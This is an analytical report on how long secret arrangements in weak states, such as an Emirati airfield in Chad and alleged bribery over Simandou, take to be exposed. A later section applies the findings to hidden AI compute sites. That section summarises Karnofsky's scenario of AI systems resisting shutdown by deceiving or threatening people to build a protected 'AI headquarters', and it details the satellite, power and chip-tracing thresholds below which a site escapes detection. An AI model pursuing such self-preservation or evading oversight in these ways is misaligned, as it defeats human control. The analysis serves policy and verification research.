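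The dispute is therefore about what the planes carried, and the hospital gives the UAE an innocent explanation for much of the traffic. The UAE says the hospital has treated more than 18,000 Sudanese refugees, and it invited the UN experts to visit. But the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation told Reuters that it had not known about the hospital until Emirati officials publicised it. The federation sent two fact-finding missions to Chad, but neither could get in for security reasons. The UN refugee agency had not referred anyone there, and three aid workers said deliveries fell far short of the volume the UAE claimed. A hospital can treat thousands of refugees while other planes bring weapons, so its existence is weak evidence of what the flights carried.

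The UAE has repeatedly denied the charge, including in a foreign ministry statement on 13 August 2023 and in its reply to the UN experts that December. Chad has said less. It demanded an apology after a Sudanese general accused it in November 2023 of helping to arm the RSF, but Sudan's foreign minister refused. Chad had not replied to the UN experts when they finished their report, eight days after they wrote to it, and it did not respond to Reuters a year later. An RSF officer said the group received no outside support and used weapons made in Sudan.

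Foreign governments apparently knew more than they said. Nine officials in the United States, Britain and the African Union told Reuters they were closely monitoring military support from the UAE to the RSF through Chad, although they had made no public accusations. One source said Emirati delegates in Washington stopped denying their support after American officials showed them intelligence, which the American government hasn't published. The *New York Times* reported, in an article reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes (2025), that President Biden had been careful not to criticise the UAE publicly because it was an ally on Iran and Israel.

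In April 2025 Sudan Tribune reported that the UN experts' next report would be less specific, leaving out findings about the flights from the UAE to Chad and not naming the source of the weapons. The UAE responded that the experts had found "no substantiated evidence" against it, according to The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war*.

Suppliers also had other routes. ADF Magazine's *Airport in Libya Used to Route Weapons to Sudan* (2026) describes a renovated airport at Kufra, in south-eastern Libya, as a key transit point for the RSF. But Libya Security Monitor's *UAE reportedly struggling to maintain air bridge to RSF in Sudan* (2026) counted 20 suspicious flights from the UAE to Libya in January 2026, six in February and none in March. It said supplies might be taking a longer route through Chad to avoid drone strikes. Since suppliers may change routes because of military danger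 as well as publicity, the use of Kufra doesn't show that exposure drove the flights out of Amdjarass.

### Tents in western Ethiopia

On 10 February 2026, Reuters' *Ethiopia builds secret camp to train Sudan RSF fighters, sources say* made a similar allegation about Ethiopia, another of Sudan's neighbours. The camp was in a forested district about 32 km from the border. The alleged recruits arrived by truck, which made flight records less useful, so Reuters relied on satellite images, 15 sources and two leaked documents. The documents were an internal note by Ethiopia's security services and a diplomatic cable from a country that Reuters did not name.

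The pictures showed forest clearing in April 2025, tents from early November and more than 640 tents by 24 November. The defence intelligence company Janes estimated they could house at least 2,500 people but could not confirm that the site was military. According to the security note, 4,300 RSF fighters were training there in early January and the UAE was supplying them.

The estimates of the number of fighters are hard to reconcile. Two military officials said they saw 56 trucks heading for the camp on 17 November, with 50 to 60 fighters in each, and another 70 trucks two days later. If the second convoy was as full as the first, the two carried at least 6,300 people, far more than the note's January count. Some may have gone elsewhere, or the officials may have overestimated. The satellite images are better evidence for the dates and the scale of the building work than for any count of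 fighters.

Eight sources, including a senior Ethiopian official, said the UAE had paid for the camp. Reuters could not independently verify this or establish what the camp was for. The UAE said it was not involved in the hostilities. The RSF and Ethiopia's government and army did not respond to detailed questions.

The report appeared ten months after the first clearing and less than four months after work on the tented area began. Middle East Eye's *The Ethiopian army base covertly supporting Sudan's RSF* (2026) later alleged, based on satellite analysis by a Yale research laboratory, that an army base at Asosa, in the same region, was also helping the RSF. As in Chad, the outside evidence showed what was built much more clearly than who had agreed to it.

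### About three months for the airfield

| Date | Use of the airfield | Bargain with Chad's rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About 21 June 2023: the first Il-76 in satellite pictures | Unknown |
| First public report of substance | 29 September 2023: the *New York Times* | None identified that establishes what they received |
| Documentary proof | None identified for the cargo | None identified |
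| Official finding | January 2024, in part: the UN experts, on the supply route | None identified |

Open Doors' *Sudan/UAE* (2023) quotes the *New York Times* report, which described a covert Emirati operation at a remote airbase in Chad that supplied weapons and drones and treated wounded fighters. The *Times* report appeared 100 days after the first Il-76 showed up in the satellite images. The delay was seven weeks if the *Wall Street Journal*'s story about the plane in Uganda counts as exposure, or four and a half months if the operation began with the first tracked flight on 16 May. The UN experts' report came almost seven months after the first Il-76 appeared in the images. Nobody is known to have established what Chad's rulers got, so strictly the delay in exposing the arrangement has not ended.

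Large planes need a long runway, and satellite images of it remain in an archive, so an investigator who gets a tip in July can check what was there in May. Archived images would also show a new data centre. But a promise between two presidents may leave nothing that a satellite or a radio receiver could record.

The payment may also have been made openly. Lynch cites a $1.5 billion loan from the UAE to Chad, made shortly before the airfield's rapid expansion, as supporting evidence. The bribes in Guinea and Congo went through shell companies, so investigators could ask why a company with no business was receiving millions. A loan to a government doesn't have to be hidden this way. The UAE also pledged $3 billion in aid and investment to Ethiopia in 2018, years before the alleged camp, so an Emirati loan by itself is weak evidence of a secret favour.

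If the money went to Chad's treasury and Déby's circle got neither private benefit nor protection, this was a secret alliance rather than a capture arrangement. The security agreement signed in Abu Dhabi on 14 June 2023 might show what Chad promised. But if the two presidents agreed on the use of the airfield in conversation, it would not appear even in the full text.

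## How long exposure took, and how much is never exposed

A flight tracker located the airfield in Chad within two weeks of the first large cargo plane appearing there, but nobody has established what Chad's rulers received for its use. In the other cases, too, outsiders usually noticed activity on the ground within months but took years to learn who had taken money for it.

### Months for sites, years for payments

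No court is known to have ruled on the allegations about Congo, Chad, Ethiopia and Oecusse. For the last three, the delay in the table ends at the first report of the activity, because no report has established what any official received.

| Case | Start | First public report of substance | Delay | Documentary proof | Official finding | Decisive source | Did it then end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
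| Liberia: arms paid for with timber and diamonds | By 22 December 1998 | 20 December 2000 | At least 2 years | 26 October 2001 | 20 December 2000 | UN panel, from flight records and witnesses | No: more arms arrived in 2002 |
| Guinea: Simandou bribes | By 20 February 2006 | 9 November 2012 at the earliest | 6 years 8 months | About April 2014 | April 2014 | A new government and the late president's widow | Yes: Guinea cancelled the rights |
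| Congo: alleged payments to Kabila's circle | By February 2013 | November 2021 | 8 years 9 months | November 2021, for the payments | None identified | Leaked bank records | The shell's accounts had been empty since 2018 |
| Mozambique: hidden loans | 28 February 2013 | 3 April 2016 | 3 years 1 month | June 2017 | November 2016 | A newspaper, during a debt restructuring | The banks had already paid out the loans |
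| Mozambique: bribes | By 28 February 2013 | End of 2018 | 5 years 10 months | July 2024 at the latest | 2022 | American prosecutors | The minister had already signed the guarantees |
| Central African Republic: Wagner's guards | January 2018 | By 31 July 2018 | 7 months at most | After September 2021 | June 2021 | News of three journalists' deaths | No |
| Central African Republic: guards in exchange for minerals | October 2017 | August 2019 at the latest | 22 months at most | June 2023, for much of the mining evidence | July 2023 | Reporters, then company papers and satellite images | No |
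| Marshall Islands: Rongelap bribes | By mid-August 2018 | 2 September 2022 | 4 years | None identified | December 2022 | FBI investigation of a New York charity | Arrests had ended the plan in 2020 |
| Timor-Leste: suspected scam centre in Oecusse | Unknown; the zone opened in December 2024 | 11 September 2025 | 9 months from the zone's opening | None identified | None identified | Police raid and UN alert | Police had already raided the site |
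| Chad: airfield at Amdjarass | About 21 June 2023 | 29 September 2023 | 100 days | None identified for the cargo | January 2024, in part | Flight records, satellite images and witnesses | No: flights continued in 2024 |
| Ethiopia: alleged training camp | April 2025: first clearing | 10 February 2026 | 10 months | None identified | None identified | Satellite images, 15 sources and leaked documents | Unknown |

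In four cases, investigators had to trace money to people in power or their relatives: the bribes in Guinea, Mozambique and the Marshall Islands, and the alleged payments in Congo. Exposure in these cases took from four years to almost nine, with an average of a little over six. Outsiders learned of the airfield, the camp, the scam centre and Wagner's guards in three to ten months.

Averages from so few cases are weak evidence, but the same difference appears within single countries, where the press, courts and government were the same for both discoveries. Mozambique's hidden loans became public two years and nine months before the bribes did. In the Central African Republic, reporters knew of the guards about a year before CNN described the mining business that helped pay for them.

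A special zone can be publicly announced while parts of the arrangement stay secret. Promoters of the Rongelap zone launched their plan at a conference more than four years before the bribes came out. The authorities in Oecusse also opened their zone publicly, so only the identity of those who had moved in was still hidden.

The Liberian deal was exposed quickly for one that involved secret payments. The money bought weapons that arrived by air, so the UN panel could trace the money from the flights. In Congo, the alleged payments bought tax exemptions and contracts, so there was no suspicious cargo to trace.

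Exposure clearly ended a deal only in Guinea, where the president who cancelled BSGR's rights was not the one who had granted them. In the Central African Republic, the president still needed his guards and kept them. In Mozambique, exposure came too late to prevent the loans.

### The deals missing from the table

These cases are known because someone exposed them, so their average time to exposure is a poor guide to how long secret deals usually last.

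Suppose outside actors make 20 secret deals in 2010. Investigators expose six of them after two years, three after six years and three after ten. Another four will come out after 20 years, and the last four never will.

Someone counting in 2026 knows of 12 deals. Their average delay is (6 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 10) ÷ 12, or five years. This understates how long a typical deal stays secret, because 11 of the 20 were still secret after eight years. Half of the known deals came out within two years, but only 30% of all the deals did. Once the four late ones came out, the average would rise to 8.75 years, but it would still leave out the four that are never exposed.

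Collecting more exposed cases would not help, because each one would have passed through the same filter. (Anyone who estimates AI chip smuggling from the smugglers whom police catch has this problem too.)

The error is larger for recent deals. A deal made in 2023 can appear in a table compiled in October 2026 only if it was exposed within about three years, while one that takes nine years to expose will be missing until 2032. The cases in Chad, Ethiopia and Oecusse all date from 2023 or later, so this cut-off may partly explain why they seem to have been exposed quickly. Wagner's guards, who arrived in 2018, are better evidence that people notice activity on the ground quickly, because a much longer delay could still have appeared in the table.

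Several start dates are also only the earliest payment or flight on record, so those delays are minimums.

### What turns up when people look harder

To estimate how much goes undetected, researchers need a group that suddenly came under closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion spread to Andersen's other clients, which included about a fifth of large listed American companies. All of them had to find new auditors. Reporters and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, searched them for similar fraud.

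The three economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies, an assumption that earlier accounting research supports. Then they compared how often frauds came to light in the two groups.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary scrutiny catches fraud at 3% of other companies and the extra scrutiny catches it at 9% of Andersen's former clients. Ordinary scrutiny then catches one fraud in three if the new auditors found all the fraud, and fewer if they missed some, because the true rate would be above 9%. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches.

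Dyck and colleagues estimated that between 29% and 52% of corporate misconduct is detected, depending on how they defined misconduct. Their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that estimate, about one large public corporation in ten commits securities fraud in an average year. They count alleged fraud, because the companies settled before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

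The share of secret payments detected in weak states is probably lower than the estimate for American fraud. That estimate is based mainly on large companies in a country with a securities regulator, a financial press and lawyers who sue when a share price drops sharply. In Conakry or Kinshasa, few people have the power to inspect a company's accounts, and those who do may owe their jobs to the president. The American estimate is not much use for mines or armed guard forces, because people can notice them without reading any accounts.

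The nine countries in the table are well-documented examples, not a complete count of what investigators have found, so it would also be wrong to triple that number and conclude that 18 similar deals are still hidden.

The method may be more useful than the number. A new government that reviews every mining contract, as Guinea's did, resembles the new auditors at Andersen's old clients, as does a leak of a whole bank's records. Researchers could estimate a detection rate for weak states by counting the previously unknown deals that such events uncovered and comparing that count with the number normally exposed. They would have to allow for new governments that accuse their predecessors unfairly.

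Debt statistics already allow something similar, because governments revise them in public. Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Debt Revelations*, compared 51 editions of the World Bank's debt statistics, covering 146 developing and emerging countries from 1970 to 2022. Countries that owe the Bank money must report their foreign public debts. When a government admits to an old loan, later editions raise the figures for earlier years. The economists therefore defined the hidden debt for any year as:

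latest figure for that year − first figure published for that year

Mozambique first reported $7.1 billion of debt for 2014, and the latest figure for that year is $8.5 billion. The difference of about $1.4 billion is a little more than the ProIndicus and MAM loans combined. Zambia's figure for 2021 rose from $12.5 billion to $15.7 billion, an increase equal to 14% of the country's annual output.

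Across all countries and years, governments initially left out about $1 trillion, and 12.6% of all lending appeared only in later editions. Upward revisions to new borrowing were four times as common as downward ones, whereas typing errors should raise and lower the totals equally often. Hidden debt was highest in countries with weak institutions. Loans from other governments and from banks were much more likely to be missing than bonds, which investors trade publicly. In Mozambique, too, the government hid the privately held loans.

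Some of the debt was left out by honest mistake, because a finance ministry may not know what its state companies have borrowed. When Zambia and Chad asked for debt relief in 2021, they needed more than six months to assemble complete figures. Some loans may also have appeared in other databases before they reached the World Bank's. But the trillion dollars includes only debts that governments eventually reported, so it omits any loan that stays secret.

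Horn and colleagues found that hidden debt builds up in good years and is revealed in bad ones, often during an IMF programme or a default, when outsiders examine the books. In a revised version of their paper, with data for up to 187 countries over more than a century, they report that nearly half of all defaults in the past hundred years coincided with large upward revisions of debt figures. This suggests the discovery in Mozambique was fairly typical.

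This study applies to weak states more directly than other research on hidden wrongdoing because its data include many of them. But it covers only deals financed by foreign loans, so it can't be used to estimate how many presidents secretly pay for their guards in gold.

### Companies that report themselves

Exposure and punishment also depend on who comes forward. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, monitors a convention that requires its members to prosecute people and companies for bribing foreign officials. The OECD (2014) analysed 427 enforcement actions completed between February 1999 and June 2014. Its later study, *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), covers 263 bribery schemes punished by June 2017.

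| How authorities learned of the bribery | 427 enforcement actions, 1999–2014 | 263 schemes, 1999–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The company or defendant reported it | 31% | 22% |
| Legal cooperation with another country | 13% | 7% |
| Police, customs and similar agencies | 13% | 2% |
| Media | 5% | 2% |
| Whistleblowers who went to the authorities | 2% | 2% |
| Unknown | 29% | 55% |

The two columns do not show a trend, because the earlier study counted defendants and the later one counted schemes. A scheme with ten defendants therefore counted ten times in the earlier study and once in the later one. The source was also unknown for more than half of the schemes. Among those with a known source, about half came from self-reports.

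None of the cases in the comparison table began with a company reporting itself. Companies that do so usually hope for a lighter penalty, and most learn of the bribes from internal audits or from checks on a business they are buying. Vale made such checks before it bought into Simandou, but BSGR hid Pentler's role from it. In Congo, a bank's auditor found the suspicious payments, but the public learned about them only from a leak three years later. A shell company set up to pay a president's relatives has no internal auditors, and a mercenary group has little to gain from reporting itself to prosecutors. The OECD's figures therefore mainly describe bribery by companies that might report themselves.

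The figures for the media probably understate its role. The OECD points out that a news story in one country may lead the police there to ask another country for help. The second country could then record that request as the source of its case, although the case started with a reporter.

These cases also took a long time to finish. According to the OECD, those concluded in 2013 took an average of 7.3 years, up from 4.0 years for those concluded in 2010, and the longest took 15 years. Part of the increase may be another cut-off effect. Many countries had only recently made foreign bribery a crime, so the first cases to finish had to be fairly quick.

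The OECD's 7.3-year figure measures the time from the last criminal act to the punishment, not the time to exposure. It leaves out the years when bribes were still being paid and includes the whole prosecution. By this measure, the Simandou case took almost 13 years, from the last payment that the arbitrators traced, in May 2012, to the final Swiss ruling in March 2025. The public had known the substance of the allegations for about 12 of those years.

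### Two years in a searchable archive

Some deals stay unknown even after reporters have the records. More than 370 journalists from nearly 80 countries had worked on the Panama Papers by the time they came out in April 2016. ICIJ's *Why We Decided To Dig Into West Africa's Offshore Links* says that the files included companies or people from 52 of Africa's 54 countries, but that many parts of the world still needed more coverage.

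In late 2017 ICIJ partnered with Cenozo, a West African reporting organisation. Reporters from 11 countries searched 27.5 million files from four leaks that ICIJ already held. According to ICIJ's *About the investigation*, many of the reporters were the first in their country to search the files. They published the results in May 2018 as West Africa Leaks. Fitzgibbon (2018) wrote in *Introducing West Africa Leaks* that the people in the stories had never faced this kind of scrutiny.

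The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, lists some of the discoveries, including a New Zealand company that had won a contract for a nonexistent slaughterhouse in Niger. ICIJ's *West Africa Leaks* (2018) mentions a Seychelles company whose owner, a friend of Liberia's former president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, had helped to lobby for a mining company. Neither summary shows that an official sold a favour, but a reporter looking for a capture arrangement would start with records like these.

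The files were already searchable, but reporters had to know what to search for. In *West Africa Leaks*, an interview on the site DataJournalism.com, Will Fitzgibbon of ICIJ said that one journalist who knows part of the story can find what hundreds of others missed. Daniela Lepiz of Cenozo said that the database needed three layers of encryption, and that a reporter might have three power cuts in two hours and have to log in and restart the search each time. Fitzgibbon also described colleagues who worked on broken laptop screens or without pay, and business executives who pressed reporters to stop investigating and threatened to end advertising contracts with their newspapers.

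For a West African deal recorded in the Panama Papers, this meant about two more years of secrecy after the leak, as long as the minimum delay for the whole Liberian case. ICIJ later brought in more African reporters, and 53 of them contributed stories from the Pandora Papers, nearly 12 million documents published in 2021. ICIJ's *Pandora Papers reporting from across Africa* describes a Russian-owned company that received ten mining exploration permits in Niger in 2007 from other companies, which had apparently negotiated for them in breach of the mining code. That story appeared 14 years later, a longer delay than any in the comparison table, though ICIJ does not say in its summary that anyone bribed an official.

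The Tax Justice Network reported in 2018, citing Fitzgibbon, that European governments had collected hundreds of millions in back taxes as a result of ICIJ's offshore leaks. But there was no evidence that any African government had recovered additional revenue from the Panama or Paradise Papers.

### Easier to watch, harder to prosecute

Most of the delays in the table are for deals that began before 2019. Since then, remote sites have become easier to watch, but proving who took money for them has probably become harder.

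New criminal sanctions against individuals for foreign bribery had already fallen from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention had never reported any sanction. Because cases take long to conclude, the recent figures partly reflect how many investigations prosecutors opened in the 2010s.

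They also stop before a change in US policy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new foreign-bribery investigations. The department resumed them that June, with priorities that included drug cartels, national security and harm to American companies. The United States has done far more than any other country to enforce laws against foreign bribery. By the OECD's count, it had punished people or companies over 128 bribery schemes by mid-2014, nearly five times as many as Germany, which came second. American authorities also recorded Cilins at the airport in Florida, charged Manuel Chang and uncovered the Rongelap bribes. A case with Chinese promoters and a Pacific atoll might still interest them for national security reasons, but a bribe with no American victim or strategic interest would be less likely to interest them.

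Reporters have lost funding as well. In early 2025 the American government froze and then cancelled much of its foreign aid, which had helped fund OCCRP and many newsrooms in poorer countries. The State Department had also paid for the project that matched cargo planes to satellite images at Amdjarass. Vetoes and late appointments have weakened the UN panels, which might otherwise have taken on some of this work.

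Company ownership has become harder to check in Europe. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule that had opened ownership registers to the public. Journalists and campaigners can still get access by showing a legitimate interest, but an open register lets a reporter look up a minister's cousin on suspicion alone. The ruling would have made little difference to the cases in the table, because most of their shell companies were in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and investigators got the owners' names from leaks, contracts and witnesses.

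Better technology helps most to expose physical sites. In 2000 the UN experts on Liberia had to visit Conakry to read flight records, but by 2023 an independent researcher could follow planes towards Chad on public websites. This work is cheap enough to do without a grant.

Better software could shorten the time that leaked files sit unread. In 2018, a reporter had to think of a name or a town and search for it. A program that can read contracts in several languages could look for every company that won a mining permit soon after it was registered. Reporters would still have to check each result against other records and ask the people named for an explanation.

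Forgers can use the same software. The suspect invoice from Congo Construction Company had a misspelled name and an impossible date. A forger who checked it with a language model would probably have corrected both.

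## What an AI operation in a weak state would leave for investigators to find

None of the deals in the comparison involved computers. If the invented country hosted an AI operation instead of a mine, a building full of AI chips would stand behind the port fence, where the mining company stored its gold.

### An "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky described a protected base of this sort in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He considered how AI systems with roughly human skills would stop people from switching them off if they worked together against humanity. They would need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might use deception, threats or promises to recruit people to rent servers and acquire property for them. The property would officially belong to humans, so he thought the authorities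 might find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He also suggested that the AIs might make a deal with a government to help defend their territory.

Karnofsky called these details speculative. His essay does not single out weak states, and it assumes, rather than argues, that AI systems would turn against people. Investigators could face much the same problem even if that assumption is wrong, because people can run AI for their own purposes under a ruler's protection. For example, a company might want to train a model that its home government had banned, or a criminal group might want to automate fraud.

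People who run a covert operation have passports, business histories and former partners who may feel cheated, as Mamadie Touré did in Guinea. An AI acting for itself would still need people to sign the lease and open the bank account, so the paperwork could look the same. But investigators who follow the money look for a beneficial owner, who is by definition a person. They might trace the chips to a human ally and conclude that the ally was in charge, and the ally might not know who was giving the instructions.

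### Servers in the country, or rented abroad

A ruler could protect an AI operation without hosting any chips. The people behind it could live in the country, register a company there and rent computing from a provider abroad. Satellite pictures of the country would show nothing unusual, because the chips would be in a large foreign data centre that serves many other customers. The best evidence would be in the provider's bills and customer files.

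Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, left rented computing out of the estimates in its study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), because American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips located in other countries. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that only two would require computing providers to check who their customers are.

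A provider can also cancel a rental, and a court in the provider's country can order it to. An outside actor who wanted the ruler to protect the machines as well would need to keep them in the ruler's country, where they would be much easier to notice.

### From the purchase order to the electricity bill

Researchers compare AI sites in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million.

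Even a 10 MW operation would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At 10 MW, that is about $380 million, including $260 million for servers and networks. Costs may not scale proportionally, but one case in Epoch's smuggling records, involving about 10,000 H100s, is valued at $250 million. That is more than 25 times what the arbitrators found Touré had received over Simandou.

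Large chip orders attract attention. Epoch's records include a Chinese company's $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed. The inspection apparently did not stop the deal, since Epoch lists the chips among those allegedly smuggled.

The equipment then has to reach the site. A data centre needs transformers, generators and cooling plant as well as servers, and in a landlocked country most of this would probably come by truck from a neighbour's port. Customs officers there would have their own records, as Cameroon's did for Wagner's timber. But the papers may use a vague description such as "computer equipment", which could also describe a shipment for a bank.

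Once running, the site uses electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. In a country whose power stations supply only 100 MW, it would take a tenth of the total, so the electricity company could hardly overlook it. But smelters, paper mills and Bitcoin mines also run around the clock, so the load alone would not show that the site was running AI. Outsiders would also need the electricity company to share its records.

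Internet traffic is probably the weakest of these traces. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that when a site trains an AI model, the distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent. A site selling AI services to customers abroad would send more, but much of it could look like ordinary business traffic.

Builders, electricians, technicians and guards would each see part of the operation, but they might understand little of it. A driver who delivers diesel can describe a guarded building with loud fans, but may not know who is using the computers inside or for what.

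The operation would pay for equipment and pay the ruler. The equipment payment needn't look suspicious, because many governments want data centres and would openly announce one. The announced data centre would give an innocent explanation for most of what outsiders could see, as the Emirati hospital in Amdjarass did. The payment to the ruler would be as hard to find as the ones in Guinea and Congo, and nothing about the building would reveal it.

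### How small a site can outsiders find?

Investigators can identify most data centres by their cooling equipment, because it is usually outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, worked out how conspicuous this equipment is at different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite would see | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site |
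|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something as small as a 12-metre container | Almost none from outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | Good |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls and extensive cooling equipment | Very good |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small looks odd. A site a tenth of the size does not need towers, and its chillers would look normal on a supermarket.

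These comparisons use American buildings. A remote district of a poor country may have no supermarkets or large hotels, so even a 1 MW site might stand out to someone already looking. Koopmanschap and Barten did not test this.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. But those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the program recognised. They acknowledge that the limit relies on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

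A perfect score on known data centres also doesn't show how often the program would mistake a factory for one. Occasional false alarms don't matter when an analyst is checking ten buildings, but they could make a search of a whole country impractical.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment makes detection harder. They also conclude that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

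Small sites matter because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. One of the proposed agreements would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100 chips, far too few for a satellite to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore have more confidence in tracking new chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory they need.

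Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count, in which researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect more work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each, but the figure is only a rough upper limit, and most of those chips may be in unremarkable places that nobody has catalogued.

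### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch's searches usually begin with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch's researchers looked at satellite pictures of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as when they were looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

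They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Then they estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

computing power in MW = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. But the method can also go badly wrong. Epoch at first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

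Much of this would be harder in a weak state. American developers usually have to apply for air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. A ruler hiding a site would not publish such records, and the company would not promote the site to investors.

Searching satellite images without a lead would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, images of the whole Central African Republic would cost more than $9 million. The newest free images are usually too coarse to show the equipment. Data centres also look different from country to country, according to the study. In a hot, dry place such as the Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

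The study covered only large sites, with capacities of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can occupy existing buildings and have no clear signature. It found that satellite images could correct companies' announcements about construction. But it acknowledged, as the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had pointed out in 2024, that satellite images cannot show the chips inside. Investigators of a hosting arrangement would mainly want to know who is using the site, and Epoch often can't tell, because AI companies rent space in data centres under secret contracts.

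404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch's statement that its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) shows that this figure refers to just 13 large American data centres, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. People have sometimes misunderstood the figure. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, describe it as 15% of 20.2 million chips, a total that Epoch did not use to calculate it.

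Epoch had chosen some of the biggest and best-documented sites in one country, so the figure does not mean that Epoch had found 15% of the world's data centres, or that a hidden site had a 15% chance of discovery.

Epoch AI has since searched much more widely, and in September 2026 its *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of global AI computing power, across 86 sites. Its methodology page now gives 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, which is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing there is. The database has since grown to 96 sites, averaging about 157 MW each. A 10 MW site would be about a sixteenth of that size, and Epoch says there are many sites below 100 MW that it hasn't found.

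### Chips that went missing

Investigators could also discover an AI operation by tracing its chips, and the best evidence on how well such tracing works comes from smuggling to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The allegations Epoch collected from indictments and news reports for 2024 and 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips.

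Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but suggests that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch includes the missing 50,000. The gap does not show that any chips went to China, since the rest might have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not counted. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

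The total of nearly 300,000 could therefore be too high, but it also leaves out unreported smuggling. Epoch estimated the full amount in two ways. The first started from the allegations, discounted them to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, and then added an allowance for undetected cases. If investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, for instance, there are four smuggled chips for each one they know of. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

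For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. This gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch had to assume a detection rate for the first estimate, so dividing 300,000 by 660,000 doesn't show that investigators detect almost half of all smuggling. Epoch used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The fraud figure it used, 33%, matches Dyck and colleagues' best estimate for American companies, so Epoch's result doesn't independently confirm theirs. The count of dealers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an assumed detection rate, but it relies on interviews with a few sellers,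 and Epoch's estimate for a typical dealer ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Even the low end of Epoch's range is enough chips for 29 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, so smugglers can evidently move enough for a hidden site. But most of the known volume came from two very large suspected operations, and both attracted investigators.

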